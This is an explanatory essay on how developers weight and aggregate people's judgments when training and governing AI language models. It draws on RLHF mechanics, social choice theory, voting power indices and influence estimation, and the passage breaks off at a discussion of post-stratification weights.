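# Weighting people's feedback in AI training and governance: equal weight and equal influence

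## From a person's judgment to a model's behaviour

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on people's judgments of the models' answers. Paid annotators compare answers, users give a thumbs up or thumbs down, and developers sometimes ask members of the public what principles a model should follow. These people are all contributors, meaning that their judgments help to train or govern the system. They often disagree, so a developer that releases one model to everyone has to combine their judgments. Treating contributors equally depends on what happens to their judgments after they give them, so counting each judgment once may not be enough, though it looks like the fair default.

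Suppose a developer recruits 100 contributors to judge answers to contested prompts. In one prompt, a user describes a mole and asks whether it sounds like cancer. A direct answer gives the most likely explanation of the symptoms, while a cautious one contains little beyond advice to see a doctor. On every prompt like this, the same 60 contributors prefer the direct answer and the other 40 prefer the cautious one. Each judgment counts once, the direct answer wins 60 to 40, and the model answers directly every time. This raises the question of what the developer owes the 40.

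A contributor's weight is the factor by which the developer multiplies that person's judgment when combining judgments. Here, every contributor has the same weight, 1.

Influence, unlike weight, is how much the outcome would change if a contributor's judgment changed or disappeared. Under a majority vote, one person switching sides makes the tally 61–39 or 59–41, and the model behaves as before. Individual contributors' influence is therefore equal only in that none of them has any. As groups, their influence differs greatly, since the model would behave the same without the 40 but would reverse its behaviour without the 60. If the model instead gave the direct answer 60% of the time and the cautious answer 40% of the time, each contributor's weight would still be 1, but anyone who changed their mind would shift those rates by one percentage point.

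Welfare is how good the outcome is for a person, judged by that person's own preferences, whether or not they influenced it. A crude measure is the share of prompts on which people get the answer they prefer.

| How often the model answers directly | The 60 get their preferred answer | The 40 get their preferred answer | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 52% |
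| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only the bottom row gives everyone equal welfare. The developer could produce that result by giving each of the 40 people 1.5 times the weight of each of the 60, or by ignoring all 100 people and tossing a coin for every prompt. "Equal treatment" could mean any of these things.

The case is stark because the same 40 people lose every time, so the losses are never spread across the group. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes how such losses add up for a user in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style, who gets a model that is wrong for them in all three ways. If each of those questions split people 60/40, and the splits were unrelated, about 6% of people would lose on all three, 22% would win on all three, and the rest would lose on one or two.

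### Training on comparisons

The best-known route from judgments to behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer trains a model using a score learned from human judgments of its outputs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the standard three-step procedure to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

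The method starts with imitation. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its existing model GPT-3 to produce similar answers. This turns a model that only continues text into one that responds to requests.

Next come the comparisons. A contributor sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and that choice is the label. OpenAI's contractors in fact ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which is the same thing in bulk: a ranking of four contains 6 pairs, a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers used the labels to fit a reward model, a learned function whose score for a response predicts how much people will prefer it. What connects scores to labels is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. For responses A and B with scores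 r(A) and r(B),

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction.

Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the labels that people gave as probable as possible. Each label carries a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the response the contributor chose. The penalty is 0.31 if P was 73% and 1.31 if P was 27%. Each label pulls on the score gap with a strength of 1 − P, so a label that the reward model predicted badly moves the gap further than one it predicted well. Labels therefore already differ slightly in influence, even though they have equal weight because each enters the sum of penalties once.

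The training formula uses the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response from each record in OpenAI's comparison data, but not the identity of the person who chose between them. Training is pooled when a developer fits one model to everybody's labels in this way. A 60/40 split among people then enters training as a 60/40 split among labels.

In the last step the reward model stands in for the people. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels attached), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores are only a proxy for what people want, and a model that chases them too hard ends up with answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human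 Preferences* (2019) did in an early application to language models. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model, starting model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how hard the developer pushes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal solution: the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × its score). Take two responses that start out equally likely, with scores half a point apart. At β = 1 the better-scoring one appears 62% of the time. At β = 10 it appears more than 99% of the time. No label has changed, and no weight either.

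RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert describes methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, and others that replace human preference with an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct. Developers also use labels that other AI models produce. Lambert says the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, so an outsider cannot tell how much of a current product's behaviour comes from human contributors.

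### Writing principles instead

People can also shape a model without comparing any answers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) discusses constitutional AI alongside RLHF. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, the "constitution", and a language model uses them to revise its own answers. Another model then uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replace human labels in training the reward model. Someone who helps to write a principle may never see a pair of answers, but their judgment affects training through a sentence that a model applies to a great many cases.

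The 60 and the 40 would still disagree about which principles belong in the constitution. One group wants a principle about answering plainly, and the other wants one about erring on the side of caution. If both are included, somebody has to decide which gives way when they conflict. Halpern and colleagues note that constitutions inherit the aggregation problem "one level up". The researchers who introduced the method put their first constitution together ad hoc, for research purposes, and developers have since tried public consultation.

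### When disagreement is not error

Most of these methods come from statistics, which treats disagreement as noise around a true value. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sets out the assumptions that each person has a preference, that the labelling task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when people differ. These assumptions are reasonable for some tasks. Whether a summary leaves out an article's main finding is a factual question, and if 40 people in 100 get it wrong, pooling the labels is a good way to find that out. The assumptions fit the mole prompt less well, because the 40 disagree because they want a more careful assistant, not because they misperceived anything. Fitting one score to both groups means choosing one side or a compromise, and reward modelling "becomes a form of preference aggregation", in Halpern and colleagues' phrase. *A Survey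 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that when pooled labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the resulting model optimises "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every comparison divided them in the same proportion, the split would be roughly 84 to 16. In the 60/40 case, two random contributors agree about 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. But the 73% average could also come from a mix of unanimous and closely divided comparisons, and OpenAI could not easily tell which, because it collected only one label on most comparisons.

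Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts and found disagreement in 85% of cases. That figure overstates how pervasive conflict is, since a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale count as disagreement. Their reliability statistic, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, is more informative. For toxicity ratings, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 even among people of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning.

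Some of this is surely noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that some labels express no underlying preference, and that the field does not yet have good tools for identifying them. But it is also a mistake to treat real preferences as noise. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) warns that designers who screen out outliers or average them away can fail to take a minority group's preferences into account where ethics requires it, which the paper calls "majoritarian collapse".

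Developers could build models that different groups adapt to their own values, instead of a single model for everyone. Ouyang and colleagues raise this possibility, but they add that such models might still affect the wider society, and that someone must still decide whose preferences to build in. Any remaining common decision requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's judgments into one collective decision or score.

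The choice of rule can settle the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, every ballot counting once:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

One rule gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Another eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, and A wins 12 to 11. A third discards the narrowest of the head-to-head majorities, which form a cycle here (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), and B wins. With only two options, as in the 60/40 case, all three rules would pick the direct answer. With a third response, perhaps a plain reading of the symptoms followed by advice to see a doctor, they may disagree.

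All of these rules satisfy anonymity, the property that swapping two people's ballots never changes the result. If one of the 60 and one of the 40 traded ballots, the tally would still be 60 to 40. Anonymity formalises the idea that "everyone counts the same", but a system that ignores everybody also satisfies it, as Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. Anonymity rules out every scheme that gives people different weights, including ones with a decent rationale. One example is weighting labels from members of a minority group more heavily when a text disproportionately affects that group, which Ouyang and colleagues suggest developers might want to do.

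### Where influence can change

A contributor's influence can grow or shrink at six points: recruitment, the number of labels, the rating scale, aggregation, optimisation and final approval.

OpenAI chose its roughly 40 contractors partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers on a labelling task. If the researchers preferred direct answers, such a test could raise the proportion of people with that preference from 60% in the population to 80% among those hired, even though everyone hired would still have a weight of 1.

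Giving each label equal weight does not give each person equal weight. If each of the 60 labels 10 prompts and each of the 40 labels 30, the minority supplies 1,200 of the 1,800 labels. OpenAI's set-up limited this kind of imbalance in two ways. The company took at most 200 prompts from any one user, and it divided the penalty for each ranking by the number of pairs in it, so that a contractor who ranked nine responses did not count six times as much as one who ranked four. OpenAI divided the penalty because the reward model overfitted otherwise, but this was also a decision about weighting.

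Rating scales often let people express how strongly they prefer a response, but Lambert reports that developers usually reduce these graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected". A weak preference from one of the 60 then counts as much as a strong objection from one of the 40. When Ali and colleagues built a two-point version of their data, they dropped the neutral ratings, so anyone who had picked the midpoint had no say on that item. Models trained on the five-point version showed about 22% more reduction in toxicity than models trained on the two-point version.

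The same researchers varied the aggregation step. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote on each item first. Some of that gain may come from having more data, because there were 5,475 ratings and only 1,761 items to vote on. They also compared two optimisation algorithms on the same ratings, and one reduced toxicity about eight times as much as the other. These experiments measured the models' behaviour, so they show that each step affects it but not which contributors gained or lost as a result.

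The developer has final approval, so even if all 100 contributors agreed on an answer, the company could still release a model that gives a different one. Bachmann and colleagues leave the developer out of the list of stakeholders in their formal model because it ultimately decides what the system will be. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions for InstructGPT and answered the contractors' questions about edge cases, and they counted themselves among the people whose preferences the model had learned.

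## How a person's influence is measured

People affect an election by voting and by changing how others vote. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished the two in "What is Equality? Part 4: Political Equality" (1987), and *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990) summarises the distinction. In his terms, a person's impact is the difference they can make alone, by voting one way rather than another. Influence also includes the difference they make by leading others to vote as they do. A newspaper owner and a reader who each have one vote have the same impact, but the owner has far more influence. Equal impact is a weak demand, because a government could censor half its citizens without reducing anyone's impact.

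Most annotators work alone and never try to persuade one another, so their influence, as the previous section defined it, is close to what Dworkin calls impact. But two contributors with the same weight can differ in influence, whereas Dworkin treats people with the same vote in equal-sized districts as having equal impact. Persuasion plays a part when a developer's staff instruct the annotators, as OpenAI's did for InstructGPT, because the staff then affect many judgments besides their own.

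Dworkin also compares citizens with officials. He notes that equality among citizens alone is easy to achieve, because the subjects of a dictatorship are equal in having no power. To show what equality between citizens and officials would involve, he imagines a senator who votes for a tax cut if and only if most constituents want one. An observer could then learn no more about the coming vote from the senator's personal opinion than from any one constituent's. An AI developer that always released whatever behaviour most contributors preferred would be in the senator's position.

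Dworkin doubts that anyone should want equal influence. On questions of justice, he says, we want officials to lead and not merely follow. Equal influence among citizens looks more attractive, mainly because it seems to explain what is wrong with a Rockefeller's political power, but he thinks the injustice of the fortune explains that just as well. If wealth were fairly distributed, Dworkin would not object to some people having more influence because they had spent more of their fair share on campaigns, studied harder, or earned other people's trust. He adds that equal influence would spoil politics as a moral activity, because people who argue about justice should care only whether they are right. It would be "a pointless minuet of deference", he says, for a citizen to hold back out of fear of persuading too many people.

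Defenders of political equality can accept much of this. Harry Brighouse, in *Egalitarianism and Equal Availability of Political Influence* (1996), asks only that influence be equally available to everyone, whether or not they use it. A citizen who chooses not to campaign therefore has no complaint, and nobody has to argue less well than they can. Brighouse bases this on equal respect for citizens, so his argument does not depend on showing that anyone's wealth is unjust. Charisma remains a difficulty for this view because people do not choose it. In AI training, the same standard distinguishes someone whom no developer asked for feedback from someone who ignored an invitation to give it.

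Equal votes also need a justification. Li (2022) observes that the political philosopher John Rawls was at best agnostic about them and allowed that limits on "one person one vote" can be consistent with justice.

### The chance of deciding a vote

The standard measures of voting power leave out persuasion and count how often a vote would decide the result. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, is based on swings. A voter has one swing for each possible set of other supporters that would lose without them and win with them, and their index is their share of all voters' swings. For the Shapley–Shubik index, which the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, voters join the supporters one at a time. The pivotal voter is the one who brings the total to the quota, the number of votes needed to win. A voter's index is the share of all possible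 orders in which they are pivotal.

Suppose a developer consults three teams of annotators with 50, 49 and 1 members. Each team votes as a block, its weight is its size, and a change to the model needs 51 votes. The team of 50 can pass the change with either of the other teams, but those two together have only 50 votes and fail. When the team of 50 votes in favour with one other team, both are needed, so each has a swing. When all three vote in favour, only the team of 50 is needed, so only it has a swing. The team of 50 therefore has three of the five swings, and the other teams have one each.

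| Team's weight | Banzhaf index, quota 51 | Shapley–Shubik index, quota 51 | Either index, quota 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3/5 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 49 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 0 |

With a quota of 51, the single annotator has as much power as the team of 49, because the team of 50 can reach the quota with either one. If the quota rises to 52 and the weights stay the same, the single annotator has no power and the team of 49 has as much as the team of 50.

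With many voters of equal weight, the shares are equal and the interesting quantity is the chance that any one of them decides the result. Take an odd number N of voters who each choose by tossing a fair coin. One voter is decisive only if the other N − 1 split evenly. Writing N − 1 as 2m, there are 2^(2m) equally likely ways for the others to vote, and C(2m, m) of them are even splits, where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to pick m people out of 2m. So

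P(decisive) = C(2m, m) / 2^(2m).

Stirling's approximation, n! ≈ √(2πn) × (n/e)^n, reduces the right-hand side to 1/√(πm). Since m is about N/2,

P(decisive) ≈ √(2/(πN)).

Each voter's power is about 8% with 101 voters and 0.8% with 10,001. A hundred times as many voters leaves each one with a tenth of the power, because power falls with the square root of the number of voters. Proposals to weight countries by the square roots of their populations rely on the same relationship.

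The formula depends heavily on the fair-coin assumption. If each voter independently favours the proposal with probability 60%, the chance of being decisive falls from 8% to 1% among 101 voters, and from 2.5% to about one in 29 billion among 1,001 voters. The Shapley–Shubik index corresponds to assuming that every level of support from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand and that everyone then votes for the proposal with that probability. Each of 101 voters then has a 1 in 101 chance of being decisive. All three assumptions are reasonable ways to describe ignorance about a future vote, but their results differ by up to a factor of eight even with only 101 voters.

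### When the same people always lose

In the earlier example, 100 contributors judge direct and cautious answers. If they voted independently by tossing coins, and a majority meant 51 votes, each would have the same 8% chance of being decisive. But 60 of them always vote one way and 40 the other, so the 40 never win, even though everyone had equal voting power in advance. Applying the Banzhaf index to the two blocs, with weights of 60 and 40, gives the larger bloc all the power and the smaller none. The index can therefore show the problem, but only after someone has decided to treat the blocs as the voters.

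Dworkin's test for the senator would give yet another result, because an observer who knew about the blocs could predict every outcome from the preference of a single member of the 60. The prediction works because that preference is evidence of what the other 59 want. If that member alone changed sides, the outcome would stay the same.

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) that members of a persistent minority, a group whose members vote alike and lose decision after decision, have less power than other people even when their votes are equal. On his account, democracy requires equal power, and majority rule can fail to provide it even though it treats all ballots the same. This is because people can often achieve something only when others are disposed to act alongside them, which he calls the power of numbers. If 100 people are split into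 lasting blocs of 60 and 40, each member of the majority has 59 allies, enough to prevail against everyone else's resistance, while each member of the minority has 39, which is never enough. Abizadeh concludes that formally unequal arrangements, such as federalism, can sometimes serve political equality better than strict majority rule.

One objection is that this confuses power with luck. Brian Barry's "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" (1980) argues that people who get what they want because others happen to want it too are lucky, and that they have power only to the extent that they could get it even if others didn't want it. If one of the 60 comes to prefer cautious answers and the other 59 do not, that person starts losing along with the 40. According to Dworkin, the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely similarly held that people who lose because their views are unpopular and their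 numbers few do not have less voting power, "one by one", than their opponents.

Neither side wins outright, because the objection is about individuals, while Abizadeh's argument is about groups, and a measure of individual voting power would miss the differences between groups. But his remedy requires someone to identify the groups, and people who agree about medical caution may disagree about politics or tone.

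### Removing a person and retraining

A reward model has no quota. Its scores move a little with every label, so nearly everyone has some influence, and the task is to estimate how much. The direct method is to delete one person's labels and train again:

influence of person i = f(model trained on everyone) − f(model trained on everyone except i),

where f is whatever the developer cares about, such as the score gap between two responses or the share of direct answers.

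For a single prompt, a person's influence can be worked out with a calculator. If each of the 100 contributors supplies one label, 60 for the direct answer and 40 for the cautious one, the best-fitting score gap between the answers is log(60/40), or 0.405. Removing one of the 60 lowers the gap by 0.017, to log(59/40), and removing one of the 40 raises it by 0.025, to log(60/39). Each member of the minority therefore has about one and a half times the influence of each member of the majority, even though their labels have the same weight. This is because a label's pull on the gap is one minus the probability the reward model gives to the answer the label favors. The model gives the direct answer a probability of 60%, so each of the 60 labels pulls with a strength of 0.4 and each of the 40 with a strength of 0.6, for a total of 24 on each side.

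This extra influence may never affect the answers users see. If the developer then trains the model very hard to maximise the scores, it gives the direct answer practically every time, whether or not any one contributor's feedback is included. The choice of f therefore determines whether a researcher measures influence on the reward model or on the released model.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Measuring 40 contractors this way takes 41 training runs, and detecting a small effect may take many more because two runs on identical data can differ by chance. The method can also miss people's contributions when their labels overlap. Suppose two annotators give identical labels, and either set alone raises a model's accuracy by ten points. Removing one annotator changes nothing because the other's labels remain, so each appears to have contributed zero.

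Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou, in *Data Shapley* (2019), deal with redundancy by carrying the Shapley–Shubik idea over to training data. Contributors join in random order, the model trains after each arrival, and a contributor's value is the average change they bring:

value of i = average over all orders of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)],

where v is the model's performance. Whichever of the two identical annotators arrives first adds ten points and the other adds none, so each has a value of five. The values always add up to the total improvement. An exact calculation requires a model for every possible subset of contributors, about 1.1 trillion models for 40 people, so researchers sample orders instead. And because v is usually accuracy on some set of reference answers, a person with a large effect in an unwelcome direction gets a negative value. A data Shapley value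 then measures usefulness to whoever chose the reference answers, which is not the same as influence.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, avoid retraining. They estimate what would happen if one label counted very slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, give the standard formula for the effect of a training example x on a quantity f:

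I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x).

Here θ denotes the trained model's parameters. The last term, ∇ℓ(x), is the gradient of the example's loss, which describes how the example pushes those parameters to change. The Hessian, H, is the curvature of the average training loss and describes how strongly the rest of the data resist that change. The first term converts a change in parameters into a change in f. Deleting one of n examples changes f by roughly −I(x)/n.

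In the one-prompt case, H is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Dividing the pulls of 0.4 and 0.6 by 0.24, and then by the 100 contributors, gives 0.0167 and 0.0250. Retraining gave 0.0168 and 0.0253, so the approximation is very close for one person, but summing individual scores is a poor way to estimate a minority's influence as a group. The estimates for removing each of the 40 people in the minority add up to a 1-point increase in the gap, from 0.4 to 1.4. Actually removing all 40 would leave only labels for the direct answer, and the best-fitting gap would have no upper limit.

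The derivation assumes a smooth, strongly convex loss (roughly, a bowl with a single lowest point) and a model that has reached that point. Large neural networks generally satisfy neither condition, and their Hessians are far too big to compute. Min and colleagues trained only a small add-on to an eight-billion-parameter model, but the Hessian for its 42 million parameters would still have had about 1.8 quadrillion entries. They approximated the Hessian with products of gradients and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence scores another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for the earlier method. Nobody can check the approximation's error directly on a model of this size because the exact calculation is infeasible, and the worst-case bound on the error grows with the square of the number of parameters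 in each layer.

The researchers tested whether the method could find bad labels. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot replies, and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer replies. In a second version, they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic replies. They then scored each label by its effect on the reward model's errors on a validation set, a separate set of comparisons they had chosen to be free of the bias. A randomly chosen flipped label scored as more harmful than a randomly chosen untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Other statistical detectors reached about 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

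In the original data, people re-examined the 100 labels with the most harmful scores for length bias. They judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties. Among 100 randomly sampled labels, they judged 13 wrong. The method finds mistakes, but more than a third of the labels it flagged were correct.

These estimates of influence depend on the validation set. When Min and colleagues used one from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. The problem is more serious for contested prompts. If the validation set came from people who like direct answers, the labels of the 40 would look harmful because they represent a different preference. A developer who removed those labels as errors, intending only to improve data quality, would be excluding the minority's preference.

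In a second experiment, the researchers made the same assumption explicitly. They simulated an expert, "Alice", who labelled 432 comparisons, and a non-expert, "Bob", who labelled 8,218 and weighted correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. Using influence scores to revise Bob's priorities raised his agreement with Alice by 15.8%, which is an improvement if Alice is right. No real annotators took part in the revision.

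### Who gains when someone takes part

None of these measures shows whom a contributor's influence helps or hurts. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, address this with what they call a participation externality. The externality of person n on person m is

Γ(n, m) = m's welfare under the model trained on everyone − m's welfare under the model trained without n.

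They calculate welfare from a model of each person's preferences, using a geometric summary of the AI system's behaviour. They call this summary the system's "impact", in a sense unrelated to Dworkin's. They also define a marginal version, the counterpart of an influence function, which gives slightly more weight to one person's label on one question instead of removing the person.

Suppose a model answers directly in proportion to the 100 contributors' labels, which is 60% of the time. Without one of the 40, the rate would be 60.6%. That person's participation gives each of the 60 about 0.6 percentage points fewer of the answers they prefer, and each of the other 39 about 0.6 points more. Summed over everyone else, the externality is about −13 points. For one of the 60, it is about +8. The total is negative for minority members only because more people disagree with them than agree, so a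 negative total is not evidence that anyone has done something wrong.

The externality also depends on the aggregation rule. When Wojtowicz and colleagues switched to a rule that guarantees everyone a minimum level of welfare, a few people whose guarantee took effect caused large welfare losses for everyone else by taking part.

It is unclear how well anyone can measure a real person's influence. The researchers split each person's choices into two random halves, estimated all the externalities from each half, and checked how closely the two sets of estimates agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

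| Decisions | Comparisons per person | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 480 | 0.90 |
| Where to send donated food | 45 | 0.46 |
| Preferred chatbot responses | 57 | 0.39 |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 69 | 0.08 |

Only the kidney data, whose respondents each answered several hundred questions, give dependable figures. The number of answers does not fully explain this, since the food data gave more dependable figures than the self-driving car data with fewer comparisons per person. For chatbot responses, the case closest to commercial training, a claim that a particular annotator helped or harmed another would rest on weak evidence.

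### Predicting people who disagree

A developer could record who gave each label and train a model to predict each annotator's ratings. The developer could then use the model to estimate how all 100 annotators would judge a prompt none of them had seen, and count the predicted judgments. Each person's influence would depend partly on how well the model predicted their judgments.

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms of this kind on 46 English-language datasets covering subjects such as hate speech, politeness and sentiment. They trained the algorithms on about 95% of the ratings and used them to predict the rest. They gave each annotator a disagreement score, which is the share of other people who rated the same text differently, averaged over the texts the annotator rated. They then compared annotators within each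 dataset.

The algorithms predicted ratings less accurately for people who disagreed more with others. An increase of one standard deviation in the disagreement score was associated with an increase of 0.025 in squared error (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033), where 1 is the square of the full rating range. On a 100-point scale, that adds about 250 to the squared error, which would turn an error of 25 points into one of about 30. The association held when the researchers left out each family of algorithms in turn.

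They had also expected worse predictions for people who had rated fewer texts, but found no significant association. This makes it less likely that dissenters could fix the problem by labelling more, although the study did not test this by adding or removing labels.

Part of the effect may be noise. Careless annotators disagree with others and are hard to predict, and the disagreement score does not distinguish carelessness from an unusual but consistent opinion. To the extent that the effect reflects real opinions, it would reduce minorities' influence even if every predicted judgment had the same weight. Suppose an algorithm predicted the 60 correctly 95% of the time and the 40 only 75% of the time. On an average prompt, it would count 57 of the 60 and 10 of the 40 as favouring the direct answer, and report a split of 67 to 33.

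## Weights set by recruitment: people, groups and countries

Even if a developer never thinks about weights, people who label more prompts have more total weight, and people the developer never recruited have a weight of zero.

In the earlier case, the 60 people who like direct answers label 10 prompts each and the 40 who like cautious ones label 30 each, so the 40 provide two thirds of the 1,800 labels. If all the labels concern the choice between a direct answer and a cautious one, the reward model gives the direct answer a probability of 600/1,800, or 33%. Hard optimisation then produces a model that is always cautious. The model follows the smaller group's preference because that group's members spent more time labelling.

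The leave-one-out measure from the previous section would not detect this imbalance. Removing one person and all their labels moves the score gap by exactly as much as it did when everyone supplied one label, because each person still accounts for the same fraction of their group's labels. To see the imbalance, the developer has to count labels per person, but pooled training keeps no record of who gave each label.

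### Evening out the label counts

The simplest remedy is to cap how many labels each person can supply. With a cap of 10, the developer keeps 600 labels from the larger group and 400 from the smaller, and discards the other 800. A cap of 20 still leaves the smaller group of 40 people with most of the labels. For everyone to contribute the same number, the cap has to be set at the lowest count in the pool, which would be 1 if one person had labelled only a single prompt.

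Alternatively, the developer can keep every label and divide a total weight of 1 equally among each person's labels. Each label from the 60 then has a weight of 1/10, and each label from the 40 has a weight of 1/30. Someone who gave one careless label and left also gets a total weight of 1.

Balanced assignment avoids the problem by giving everyone the same number of prompts from the start, here 18 each for the same total.

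| Method | Labels used | Share of weight held by the 40 | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1,800 | 67% | 1,800 |
| Cap of 20 | 1,400 | 57% | 1,400 |
| Cap of 10 | 1,000 | 40% | 1,000 |
| Weight of 1 over label count | 1,800 | 40% | 1,364 |
| Balanced assignment | 1,800 | 40% | 1,800 |

The last column is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would give an equally precise estimate. Survey statisticians calculate it as

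(Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the weight of each label. For weights of 1 over the label count, Σw is 100 and Σw² is 600 × (1/10)² + 1,200 × (1/30)², or 7.33, which gives 1,364. All the figures in the column are generous, because the formula treats labels as independent. If each person answers every prompt of this kind the same way, the data contain only 100 opinions, whichever method the developer uses.

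Even when totals are equal, weight on a particular topic can also be unequal. If the 40 had labelled all the medical prompts and the 60 everything else, only the 40 would have had a say on medicine. A developer who assigns the prompts can give everyone some on every topic, but has to plan this before collecting labels and turn down extra labels from people who would happily do more.

Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) assigned work this way in *Whose Preferences?*. In an earlier dataset on the same subject, annotators could label as many items as they liked, so a few might have supplied most of the labels. The new study gave each of 1,000 people 20 pairs of social media comments, spread evenly over four categories, and at least 10 people judged each pair. The comments in a pair were nearly the same but mentioned different groups, such as two religions. Annotators decided whether it would be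 unfair for a moderator to delete one and keep the other, and guessed what the average American would answer.

Since everyone gave the same number of labels, a few prolific people could not have produced the differences between groups. The odds of accepting different treatment for the two comments were 0.79 times as high for annotators whose education ended with high school as for graduates, and 0.81 times as high for political independents as for Democrats. Age also mattered, but the paper's text and its table of odds give opposite directions for the effect. Gender, race and LGBTQ+ identity made no significant difference to people's own opinions, though race and LGBTQ+ identity did affect their guesses about the average American significantly. The researchers had picked the 1,500 most contested pairs from the earlier dataset, so ordinary moderation decisions would probably divide people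 less.

### Equal weight for groups

Lerner and colleagues also tried giving equal weight to each group instead of each label. They trained a separate classifier on the labels from each of nine groups (two genders, two racial categories, two age bands and three political affiliations) and combined the nine classifiers' predictions by vote. They compared this vote with a single classifier trained on everybody's labels, for each of the 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics. The vote predicted judgments significantly better for 9 combinations and significantly worse for none. For the smallest combination, five non-white Republican women aged 38 or over, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%.

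Equal weighting probably explains only part of the gain. Accuracy also rose, from 61% to 64%, for the 290 white Democratic women aged 38 or over. Several models voting together often beat a single model because some of their errors cancel out, so a fairer comparison would have been with nine models trained on everyone's labels. The classifiers also learned from guesses about the average American, because the earlier dataset contained few personal opinions.

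"Equal weight per group" also depended on how the researchers defined the groups. Each annotator belonged to four groups. Political groups had three of the nine votes and gender groups had two. Non-binary annotators had no classifier because there were only 12 of them.

Later work tested whether group differences carry over to language models. Ali and colleagues, whose German and American ratings were discussed earlier, took equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups and trained separate models on each. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored about 5 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 points. The pattern held across seven base models.

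These results don't show that one group has better judgment. Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants had, and conservatives had rated them higher than liberals had, so training on these higher ratings may have changed the models less. Another AI model scored the outputs, and its scores may match some groups' idea of emotional awareness better than others'. The effects were also smaller than the 8.4-point drop in toxicity from keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote, a choice that seems technical rather than political.

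Demographic groups are a rough guide to individuals, since members of the same group agreed only weakly in Ali and colleagues' data. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that some earlier studies found demographic details useful for predicting people's labels without checking whether a bare ID number for each annotator would work as well. In its own experiments, a language model trained on such details predicted labels better than one that saw only the text, but according to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), the demographic details did not cause the improvement. A developer who gives two groups equal weight may therefore do little for members who disagree with their own group.

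### Reweighting a pool to match a population

Groups can also serve as a means of treating persons equally. Suppose 1,000 annotators give one label each, and 50 of them belong to a group that makes up 20% of the population. Survey researchers correct such a mismatch by post-stratification, which gives each member of a group the weight

w = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool.

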